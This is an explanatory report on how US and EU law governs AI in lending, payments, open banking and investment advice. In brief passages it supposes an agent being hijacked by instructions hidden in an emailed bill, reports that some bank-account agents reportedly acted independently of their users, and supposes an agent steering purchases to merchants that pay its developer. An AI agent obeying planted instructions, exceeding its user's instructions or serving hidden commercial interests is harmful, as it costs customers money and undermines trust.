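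When a lender combines a score with a person's judgment, the reasons it gives for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. In the case of the lender's agent described earlier, suppose an applicant passes the conventional score, but the language model recommends refusal after reading the bank statements, and the bank agrees. The letter must give the factors that drove that recommendation. If the bank cannot find out what they were, it cannot write a lawful letter and should not use the model for that step.

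The notices are meant to help expose discrimination and to let applicants improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes. If the agent missed a page of someone's payslip and recorded half their salary, a letter citing "income" would give the applicant a chance to notice the error.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relies on a credit score from a credit bureau to disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, so listing them does not satisfy ECOA. The requirement also covers insurers, employers and landlords who use credit reports.

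### One application, two sets of reasons

The numbers in this example are invented. A bank scores applicants for a personal loan on five factors, adds up the points and refuses anyone who scores below 200. One applicant scores 186.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who barely passed | Gap | Average for all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 52 | 50 | +2 | 70 | −18 |
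| Card balances relative to limits | 30 | 38 | −8 | 46 | −16 |
| Length of credit history | 28 | 41 | −13 | 38 | −10 |
| Income relative to debts | 36 | 40 | −4 | 42 | −6 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 34 | +6 | 34 | +6 |
| Total | 186 | 203 | −17 | 230 | −44 |

The commentary expressly allows the bank to choose the reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or with all applicants. If the bank's letters give two reasons, the applicant's letter will cite card balances under either method. The other reason will be length of credit history under the first method and payment history under the second.

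One method ranks payment history as the applicant's biggest problem, while the other doesn't count it as a problem because people who barely pass have often missed payments too. The commentary allows either method. But the first letter might lead the applicant to think that waiting is the main remedy, while the second might prompt them to set up automatic payments.

This scorecard gives fixed points for each factor, so the only disagreement is over whom to compare the applicant with. In a machine-learning model, each factor's contribution can also depend on the method used to calculate it. Suppose high card balances alone lower an applicant's score by 10 points and a short credit history alone has no effect, but the two together lower it by 30. Low income always lowers it by another 15.

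One method improves a single factor at a time and counts the points regained, which gives 30 for balances, 20 for credit history and 15 for income. SHAP, described earlier, averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could enter the calculation, and gives 20 for balances, 15 for income and 10 for credit history. A letter listing the top two reasons would cite balances under both methods, but the second reason would be credit history under the first method and income under SHAP.

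The commentary allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either accepted method. It does not define how similar they must be, and the two accepted methods can already produce different results. This is a standard gap that predates AI, but AI has widened it. A lender could try several methods and give the applicant whichever reasons sound least embarrassing, and the applicant would be unlikely to find out.

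### What the CFPB said about algorithms, and what it withdrew

The CFPB addressed AI in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that the notice duty applies equally when lenders use complex algorithms, including "black-box" models that they do not understand well enough to meet the duty.

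The other circular, released in September 2023 (CFPB, 2024), concerned the checklist of common reasons on the sample form that many lenders use. A lender may not tick the nearest reason if it is not the true one. For example, if an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely need to give details such as the type of shop or the goods.

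The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It was one of 67 documents withdrawn that day. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that they included multiple items on notices for AI-based refusals and a 2012 bulletin on discriminatory effects. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, acting director Russell Vought wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

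Lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. The circulars had never imposed legal requirements on lenders, and they drew most of their reasoning from the statute, Regulation B and its commentary. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarizes the agency's April and May 2026 changes to Regulation B, and none of the changes it lists alters this duty. A lender cannot defend a vague letter by saying that its model is complicated.

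Lenders and applicants lost the CFPB's answers to hard cases, such as whether "purchasing history" is a specific enough explanation. A court could still find those answers persuasive. But the CFPB is unlikely to bring a case based on reasoning it has told its own staff not to use, so enforcement now depends more on bank regulators, states and private lawsuits.

### Discrimination that nobody intended

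A lender can discriminate by treating people differently because of their race or sex. It can also discriminate by applying the same policy to everyone, if that policy happens to exclude far more people from one group. Lawyers call the second kind disparate impact, and Regulation B's test for it was the "effects test."

Suppose a model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. Under the usual disparate-impact test, the lender would have to show that the model served a legitimate business need. It could still lose if another model met that need with a smaller gap in approval rates. If an alternative predicted defaults almost as well and approved 58% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, the lender would have trouble defending its original model.

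The effects test matters for machine learning because a model can reproduce racial patterns through apparently neutral data, such as where people live or studied, even if nobody intends this or knows about it. The test therefore prevented a liability gap.

Regulation B had contained the effects test since 1977. The CFPB removed it in a rule published on April 22, 2026, which took effect on July 21. The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for an effects test. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a neutral factor can still be unlawful if it acts as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis. An algorithm can find proxies on its own without its developers having any such intention.

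The CFPB's main argument rests on the text of ECOA, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The agency reads that phrase as referring to a lender's reasons, not to results. It notes that earlier officials had relied largely on legislative history, the record of what Congress discussed. It also argues that disparate-impact liability may push lenders to balance approvals by race, which could violate the Constitution.

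Opponents reply that Congress, courts and regulators accepted the test for half a century. NCLC (2026), a consumer law center, adds that the change carries out a 2025 executive order to remove disparate impact from agencies' rules and enforcement. The order explains why the change came when it did, but it does not settle what the statute means. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued the CFPB in May. Their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), accuses the agency of dismantling some of the Act's fundamental protections. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis, so they would lose business if lenders stopped testing for disparate impact.

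The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so the new text now applies to lenders. Briefing continues until January 12, 2027. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the losing side is likely to appeal and the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. The blog notes that ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports this kind of liability.

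The effects test is gone from the federal regulation for now, but rejected applicants can still sue under ECOA and argue that the statute itself covers disparate impact. Courts do not have to defer to the CFPB's reading. Mortgage applicants can also use the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015. Courts and state agencies have interpreted New York's and Illinois's fair-lending laws to cover discriminatory effects. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its rule.

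A national lender therefore still has good reason to test its models for disparate impact, though a lender that operates only in states without such laws has less reason to do so.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

Massachusetts has applied existing law to the use of AI in lending. In April 2024 its attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, issued an advisory explaining that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws cover AI. In July 2025 her office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used algorithmic models to decide who could borrow and on what terms. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

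The allegations covered most of the life of a lending model:

- **Training.** Earnest trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary decisions that people had made.
- **Inputs.** For one product, a model used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's school or college. This made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to face refusal or worse terms.
- **Testing.** Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact.
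- **Fixed rules.** A "knockout rule" automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.
- **Letters.** Some adverse action notices were inaccurate, so applicants could not understand their own creditworthiness.

Earnest agreed to stop using the school default rate and the immigration rule. It also agreed to set up a detailed governance structure, write policies for its use of AI, and report regularly to the attorney general.

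This case is good evidence for reusing existing rules, because no AI statute was necessary and the same body of law covered a learned model, a simple automatic rule and arbitrary human decisions. A rule about effects was also useful, because the default rate at someone's college could plausibly predict repayment, and an investigator might struggle to prove that anyone chose it to exclude Black borrowers.

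Earnest settled, so no court tested the allegations. It had used AI-based underwriting since 2014, 11 years before the settlement, according to ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M over AI lending* (2025). The settlement's duties to govern and report on AI bind only Earnest, although other lenders will have noticed them.

The legal basis has also weakened. The National Law Review reports that the case rested on the Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act and on ECOA. Under the CFPB's new reading, the federal claim about the school default rate would probably fail without proof of intent. The state claim would still give borrowers in Massachusetts some protection, but borrowers in other states would have none unless their state has a similar law and an attorney general willing to use it.

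### Two European rulings on credit scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. A firm may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, the law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. When the decision depends on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. People can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved."

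In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied these provisions to SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the bureau had calculated it, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

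The court disagreed. It held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and the restrictions apply to the bureau. The court was concerned that SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the bureau would not have to. Banking-as-a-service creates the same problem, but in this case a court closed the gap by interpreting an existing general law.

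The ruling left open how strongly a lender must rely on the score. A bank could also have an employee review each case, and the bureau could then argue that the score was only one input, even if the review was little more than a formality.

The court's February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria concerned a person who was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If a firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

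In the invented example above, the applicant was 14 points short. If lower card balances would have earned them 46 points instead of 30, a European lender could tell them that lower balances alone would have got them the loan. This explanation is more useful than the words "card balances" in an American letter, but it is incomplete because other changes might also have worked, and the lender chooses which one to mention.

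The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from November 20, 2026, gives borrowers similar rights. They can ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. These rights apply even if the decision is only partly automated, whereas the GDPR's restrictions cover only fully automated decisions.

### What the AI Act adds

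The EU AI Act classifies credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk. Fraud detection and systems that assess companies are exempt, and car and home insurance are not listed as high-risk. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on classification. O'Connor, a lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, expects them to have significant implications for lenders.

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it; a bank that builds its own model is both. Most of the duties listed earlier, such as technical documentation, fall on the provider, which must also examine the training data for bias and check the system's accuracy before putting it on the market or into use. The deployer must assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the system is being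 used. Before first using it, lenders and the insurers covered by the Act must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for credit and insurance systems. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that were to check compliance. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, calls the postponement significant.

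Supporters of reusing existing rules can fairly point out that the EU's new statute did not close the gap in standards. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate and well governed, but the EU then had to wait for someone to define what that means in practice.

Many systems already in use by the new date of December 2027 will also be exempt, because the high-risk duties will apply to them only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that launches a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. Firms may hurry to launch models before the deadline or avoid redesigning old ones.

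The AI Act entitles people to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. The amendment postponed only parts of the chapter on high-risk systems, and this right is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that makes credit scoring high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A lender would probably argue that nobody can use the right before then.

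The amendment made it easier to test for discrimination. A bank cannot measure whether its model treats ethnic groups differently without some data on ethnicity, which the GDPR normally restricts. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The amendment extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. In the United States, Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, so they often estimate it from names and addresses.

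### The European Banking Authority's comparison

European banks already had to manage their models, technology and lending standards under banking law. The European Banking Authority (EBA) compared those requirements, and others in areas such as payments and digital resilience, with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 it reported "no significant contradictions" and described the Act as complementary to existing law, according to Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU’s AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes*.

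The finding weakens the complaint that the AI Act would force banks to follow incompatible rules, but it doesn't address the complaint about duplication, because compatible rules can still require two sets of paperwork. The Act reduces some of this duplication. For example, a bank can meet much of the duty to have a quality management system by following the governance rules that already apply to it under financial services law.

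Both sides of the wider debate can use the EBA's work. Opponents of the Act can ask why Europe needed it if banking law already covers most of the same subjects. Supporters can answer that the Act protects applicants from bad decisions, whereas banking law is mostly meant to protect banks from bad loans. A model that wrongly rejects thousands of reliable borrowers may hardly affect a bank's finances. The supporters have the better argument, although data protection and consumer law already gave applicants some protection.

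### What each route reaches

| | US credit law | EU data protection law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | Yes | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| Decisions covered | All credit refusals, by people or software | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Creditworthiness checks on people, and life and health insurance pricing, if they use AI |
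| What the applicant receives | The main reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them | On request, how their data led to the result | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Bias testing before use | ECOA does not require it | A general assessment of risks to people | The provider must examine the data for bias |
| Unintended discrimination | Disputed under ECOA, unlawful in some states | No specific ban | No specific ban |

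Europe's protection against discrimination is stronger than the last row suggests. Two older EU directives ban indirect discrimination in access to services, one on grounds of race or ethnic origin and the other on grounds of sex. Neither mentions AI. The first gives Europe a clearer ban on racially discriminatory effects in lending than the CFPB now recognizes.

The American rules cover more kinds of credit decision than the EU's AI Act, because they apply whether or not the lender uses AI, and to loans for businesses as well as people. Earnest's rule about immigration status would probably fall outside the AI Act, which does not count software as AI if it only follows rules written by people. American applicants also learn of their rights without having to ask, while Europeans may not get an explanation unless they request one.

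The AI Act's main advantage over ECOA is that it requires someone to look for bias before the first applicant applies. The process under ECOA usually starts with a refusal, and a pattern of discrimination becomes visible only after many people have suffered from it. The Act also puts duties directly on a developer that sells a scoring system to lenders, while ECOA mainly holds the lender responsible. But unlike ECOA, the Act does not entitle a rejected applicant to compensation, so a European would have to sue under another law.

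Neither route has proved stable. The CFPB removed the effects test without Congress changing the statute, and a future CFPB could try to restore it the same way. The EU needed new legislation to delay the AI Act, which is harder, but it passed it before the duties on credit scoring began to apply.

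## AI agents that act for customers

US credit law can cover a lender's AI because the lender chose the tool and is responsible for the result. Most financial rules work this way. But customers have begun to use their own AI to deal with banks, and the company that supplies it may not be a financial firm.

Meta launched an assistant called Muse in September 2026. Users can share their balances, transactions and investments with Muse through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Other agents log in with the customer's username and password, and some of those can move money. The bank then receives an instruction with the right password and may not know that software sent it.

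### When a transfer is unauthorized

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects consumers who pay electronically from a bank account, for example by debit card or online transfer. The CFPB implements it through Regulation E. *12 C.F.R. Part 205*, Chan Robles' reprint of the rule under its old numbering, defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it "without actual authority" and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

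If a thief uses a stolen card or password, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they tell the bank:

- **Within two business days** of learning of the theft, they lose at most $50.
- **Later, but within 60 days** of the statement that shows the transfer, they lose at most $500.
- **After 60 days**, there is no limit on their liability for further transfers that an earlier report would have prevented.

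The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorized, and it cannot raise the limits on a customer's liability because the customer was careless, for example by writing their PIN on their card.

Regulation E treats transfers differently when the customer has handed over access. It excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave an "access device", unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The CFPB's definition of an access device covers any card, code or other means of reaching the account, so it includes an online banking password. The official commentary, reprinted in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, applies the exclusion to family members and others who exceed the authority the customer gave them. For example, a customer who lends his brother a card to buy groceries bears the loss if the brother buys a television.

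Lawyers disagree about how far this applies to AI. Goodwin, a law firm, calls the question "largely settled" in its client alert *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), saying that a customer who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what follows. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, treats the question as open in its white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). The group asks whether a customer who connects an agent has "provided" an access device, and what happens if someone hijacks the agent. Its doubts carry some weight because banks would benefit if customers bore these losses.

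### A $200 bill and a $2,000 payment

Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay a $200 electricity bill, but the agent misreads the decimal point and sends $2,000. The customer owed $200, so the dispute is about the other $1,800.

| Reading of Regulation E | Reasoning | Who bears the $1,800 at first |
|---|---|---|
| The customer gave the agent's company access | The exclusion for access devices applies | The customer |
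| The agent is the customer's own tool | The customer made the transfer | The customer |
| The transfer was unauthorized | The customer never gave authority for $2,000 | The bank, except for $50 to $500 |
| The transfer was an "incorrect" one | Regulation E also requires banks to correct errors | The bank |
| The agent's company is itself a "financial institution" | The company took an instruction for $200 and sent $2,000 | The agent's company |

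The first two readings reach the same result for different reasons. Under Regulation E, a "person" is a human being or an organization, so the software cannot be the person who received the password. A bank could say that the company behind the agent received it. If the agent runs on the customer's own computer and no company has the password, the bank could compare the agent to a web browser.

The third reading gives the customer the best chance of using the liability limits, but a court would have to find that neither of the first two applies. The electricity company will also probably credit the extra $1,800 to the customer's account, and the bank could argue that this credit is a benefit, which would take the transfer outside the definition.

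*New Reg E Liability* (2026), from another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw, raises the fourth reading. It warns that banks "may unwittingly find themselves underwriting the risk" that agents get transactions wrong, because banks must correct incorrect transfers as well as unauthorized ones. That reading seems strained when the bank carried out exactly the instruction it received. It would fit better if the agent had asked for $200 and the bank's system had sent $2,000.

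The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that a "financial institution" includes any company that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers, even if it holds no accounts. A technology company that issued customers a separate payment credential for its agent could meet that test. A company whose agent logs in with the customer's bank password probably would not, because it has issued nothing, so the less secure design would carry fewer legal duties.

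The customer in this example will probably recover the money, since an electricity company has little reason to keep an overpayment. If the agent had paid a stranger, the choice between these readings would determine who had to bear the $1,800 loss.

The official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized if a thief obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. Fraud is harder to classify when someone hides instructions in an emailed bill, because the fraudster manipulates the software that has the password without ever obtaining it. A court could treat this as theft by other means, in which case the customer would lose $50, or as an agent exceeding its authority, in which case the customer would lose the full amount of the transfer.

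A customer's protection also depends on the means of payment. Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized payments to $50, but it treats a payment as authorized if the person making it had even "apparent" authority. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin notes that this gives them more room to back out of an agent's purchase, and that in practice the merchant bears the loss. A small business has less protection than a consumer. Under the state laws that govern commercial payments, a payment order generally binds the business, even if nobody authorized it, as long as the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

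### The company behind the agent

A customer who cannot recover from the bank may turn to the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin thinks this is where "the real risk lives", because the statutes do not say what happens when an agent exceeds its instructions, and courts would have to decide case by case. Its example is an agent that books a flight meeting every condition the user set, but the ticket is unusable because the passenger must clear customs and recheck their bags during a one-hour connection.

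A human agent owes the customer a duty of loyalty. For instance, a home buyer's agent who is also taking money from someone else must disclose this and get the buyer's consent. The bankers' white paper expresses doubt that these principles apply to software because, under the standard definition, an agent must be someone who can agree to act for another. Without the duty, an AI agent could steer purchases to merchants that pay its developer. The law against deceptive practices might still apply if the developer had presented the agent as working for the user.

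Small claims would be hard to pursue in any case, and few people would hire a lawyer over $1,800. Participants in the 2025 symposium behind the white paper pointed to legal costs and to arbitration clauses, which stop customers from bringing a class action.

Private rules cover part of the regulatory gap. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. FS Vector, the consultancy that published *Agentic Payments*, is promoting a framework from Meta and an industry coalition in which a digital "intent mandate" would define what the agent may do. A mandate that capped the electricity payment at $250 would have stopped the $2,000 transfer, however Regulation E is interpreted.

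Card payments developed the same way, with networks choosing to offer cardholders more protection than the law required. But network rules bind only those who use the network. The white paper warns that agents looking for lower fees may send payments through newer systems, such as those based on stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value), which may not offer the same protection.

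### The same mistake in Europe

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, similarly treats a payment as authorized only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer is liable for at most €50 if a card or password is lost or stolen. The UK kept the same structure in its own regulations, with a limit of £35.

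If the agent used the customer's bank password to send €2,000, the customer could argue that they consented only to €200. The bank would answer that sharing the password broke the customer's duty to keep it safe. A customer who breaks that duty intentionally or through gross negligence bears the whole loss, so this customer might lose the full €1,800. American law has no such test for carelessness, but under the first reading of Regulation E the customer would bear the loss too.

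European law makes the mistake less likely. Banks must generally require two separate proofs of identity for an online payment, such as a password and a phone, and must tie the approval to the exact amount and recipient. The customer's phone would show €2,000 before the money left. A customer who approved the payment without reading it would still have authorized it. If the bank didn't require the second proof, the customer normally bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently.

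The larger difference is that Europe licenses companies that start payments from accounts held elsewhere. These "payment initiation" providers may not change the amount or the recipient. If the agent's company had this license and the agent turned a €200 payment into €2,000, the bank would refund the customer and then recover the money from the company. Legislators wrote these rules for payment apps, before language models, but the rules fit AI agents quite well. They are among the stronger examples of reusing existing rules, if the company gets the license. A company whose agent quietly logs in as the customer is breaking the rules, but the customer may not find out until something goes wrong.

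Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, reports that the EU's Digital Fairness Act, proposed on November 11, 2026, would cover consumer contracts made by AI agents. The act would require disclosure of conflicts of interest and settings that let consumers control the agent. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to approve it.

### What American banks did in October 2026

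On an October 13 earnings call, JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon said the bank, the largest in the US, would not let in "just any outside agent" because that was too risky for clients and the bank. The chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said JPMorgan blocks some services that use customers' credentials to let agents move money, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The executives added that customers could be liable if an agent with their password did something they did not want, which is the first reading in the table above.

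Nine days later, Mills (2026) reported on the news site Axios that major banks were detecting outside agents inside customer accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a password, in breach of the bank's terms. Some agents had contacted call centers or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, and Bank of America and Citi were restricting them.

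The evidence for the detections is thin. It comes from unnamed sources, and Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report. Mills does not say how many accounts were affected or how much money, if any, was lost. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", though this does not rule out agents that customers had let in. The claim that agents acted independently is the weakest part, because Mills also says that many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's activity.

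The restrictions are well documented, and the banks' reasons are plausible. A stolen password and a shared one look alike to the bank, but it has to prove which it was before it can make the customer pay. Hong also cites a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance on a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organizations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Those agents worked for criminals, so the campaign is not evidence about agents that act for customers.

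Banks also have a commercial reason to block agents, which their executives did not mention. An agent that compares savings rates or moves idle cash would lose them low-interest deposits, and blocking it also keeps customers on the bank's own app.

Most banks already allow or are moving toward read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not act on it. In August, the German bank Scalable Capital went further and opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. They can prepare trades for the user to approve but cannot make payments or withdraw money. Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are developing a standard called Poppy that would let an agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. Such a standard would address the banks' stated problem more directly than a ban.

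No federal regulator appears to have responded publicly to the restrictions. The OCC's November framework covers AI that banks use themselves. Courts may address the issue before regulators do. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers think agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

### Open banking on hold

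Whether a bank may shut out a customer's agent depends partly on open banking, the principle that customers can share their account data with other companies. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives American consumers a right to their data, subject to rules from the CFPB. The agency finished its rule in October 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, the rule would have required banks with at least $850 million in assets to give customers, and third parties they authorize, 24 months of transactions along with other account information. Banks could not have charged for the data.

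Banks sued, and the CFPB's new leadership decided to reconsider the rule. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky suspended the compliance dates until one year after the litigation ends, according to Dodd Frank Update's *Court grants CFPB request to stay data privacy rule compliance dates* (2025), so the first deadline, April 1, 2026, passed without effect. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026) reports that the CFPB sent a replacement proposal to the White House for review in August 2026. The agency planned to lift the ban on fees, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). Experts in Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) say that either banks or financial technology companies will probably sue, whatever the CFPB decides about fees.

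Banks do not currently have to comply with any federal open-banking rule, and their contracts with customers largely determine which agents can access accounts. JPMorgan says it supports data sharing through open-banking providers. If the CFPB lifts the ban on fees, banks will be able to charge for the only route they leave open to agents.

According to CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*, the bureau is also reconsidering who may act as a consumer's "representative". If the word covers only people with a legal duty to act in the consumer's interest, most AI companies would have no right to the data. Even the 2024 rule, which is about information, would not have given agents a general right to operate an account or settled who pays for their mistakes. In Europe, by contrast, a bank must accept payments that licensed providers start unless it has an objective reason to refuse the provider,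 such as suspected fraud.

### Could agents start a bank run?

One academic argument holds that agents acting for depositors could bring down a bank even if every agent did what its user wanted.

Banks lend for years with money that depositors can withdraw at any time. This works because most depositors leave their money where it is. Someone with $20,000 in an account paying 0.5% gives up $700 a year if another bank pays 4%, but many people never get around to switching. An agent told to "maximize my interest" would switch immediately. If a rival bank raised its rates, agents could move a large share of deposits in a day. Agents told to minimize risk could do the same if many of them read the same worrying press release.

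Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after it announced losses and depositors tried to withdraw well over $100 billion in two days. Runs have usually started this way, with depositors who had reason to worry about their bank. The economists Correia, Luck and Verner examined more than 5,000 bank failures and found that most of the banks were already insolvent. A run by depositors seeking higher interest would be different because it could hit a healthy bank.

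Suppose a bank has $10 billion of deposits and $1.5 billion in cash and assets it can sell quickly. If agents move a quarter of the deposits, it must find another $1 billion. Losing a quarter of its deposits would not necessarily make a bank insolvent, though the argument assumes it would. A sound bank can borrow against its loans, including from the Federal Reserve, and raise the rates it pays on deposits to win customers back. Both cost money, and a bank that had to sell long-term bonds at a loss could still fail.

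The closest existing rules cover deposit brokers, whose business is placing other people's money with banks. Regulators distrust brokered deposits because the money leaves quickly when another bank pays more. Failing banks have also used these deposits to grow, since deposit insurance makes savers indifferent to a bank's health. Federal law therefore lets only well-capitalized banks accept brokered deposits freely. Banks with less capital need a waiver from the FDIC or may not accept them at all.

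All of these limits apply to the bank. Congress wanted to stop weak banks from taking such deposits, and saw no need to control the brokers or their clients. Applied to AI agents, the law has three weaknesses:

- **The definition.** The law exempts an agent whose "primary purpose" is something other than placing money with banks. A general assistant that also books flights would probably qualify.
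- **What the bank can see.** Traditional brokers use accounts that banks can recognize. An agent moves money from the customer's own account, so the bank may see only that the customer has connected some outside service.
- **Missing powers.** Securities regulators can regulate securities brokers directly. Banking law gives the FDIC no similar authority over deposit brokers, so it could not order an AI company to slow down its agents' withdrawals.

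Under the proposal, Congress would give the FDIC that authority. The FDIC could then require agents to identify themselves to banks, limit how fast they withdraw money, or stop them from moving deposits to or from weak banks. Blocking withdrawals from a weak bank would be hard to defend because customers who used an agent, including those with more than the insured $250,000, couldn't get their money out while everyone else could.

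Regulators could act without Congress by treating accounts connected to outside software as less stable under existing liquidity rules. Those rules require large banks to hold cash and safe, easily sold assets against deposits that are likely to leave quickly. The affected banks would lend less as a result. The change would also penalize some stable deposits, because a customer who uses a budgeting app is not necessarily looking for a higher interest rate. It would reduce the damage from a run but would not regulate the agents themselves.

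### Whether earlier automation posed the same problem

The claim that agents will let someone broker deposits without the bank's knowledge "for the first time" is doubtful. The same argument includes the concession that ordinary scripts, combined with the connections that financial apps use, could already do everything it describes. In the United States, a service called MaxMyInterest has for about ten years moved customers' cash automatically between their own accounts at different banks to earn better rates. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors needed only phones and advice from the same few venture capital funds to start a run on the bank.

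The gap in the law is therefore older than AI agents, but agents differ from earlier services in two ways. Earlier services followed programmed rules, such as moving $500 whenever a checking account fell below $100, so a regulator could read the rule and predict the result. It is harder to predict what an agent will do when told to "maximize my interest". Earlier services also had few customers, who had to find a specialist service and sign up for it. If every phone came with the same function, a minor weakness in the law could become a serious one.

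For now this is a forecast. Nobody has shown that agents manage a significant share of deposits anywhere, and the October restrictions make it harder for them to do so. An agent with read-only access cannot withdraw money, but it can still advise a million users to withdraw theirs on the same morning.

### Must an agent that gives investment advice register?

Software cannot register with a regulator, so any duty to register falls on the company behind it. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. Automated advisers such as Wealthfront register because they plainly meet this definition. They owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the clients' interests first.

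A general-purpose agent is a harder case. If it only explains what an index fund is, the company offering it is probably not an adviser. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that publishers of impersonal investment newsletters do not have to register as advisers, and a general explanation resembles such a newsletter. If the agent reads the user's portfolio and recommends selling one stock to buy another, the advice is personal, and the company's claim to the publisher exclusion looks much weaker. The company might then argue that it is not in the business of giving investment advice, or that a monthly fee for an assistant that does many things is not compensation for advice. The first argument is debatable, and the second is less promising because the SEC has long read "compensation" to include almost any economic benefit.

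An agent that places trades raises the separate question of whether its developer is a broker, defined as a person in the business of "effecting transactions in securities for the account of others". The developer could say that it only licensed a product and that the user made the trade, much as a bank might say that the customer made the $2,000 transfer. This argument would protect the developer at the user's expense, as it does the bank in the payment case.

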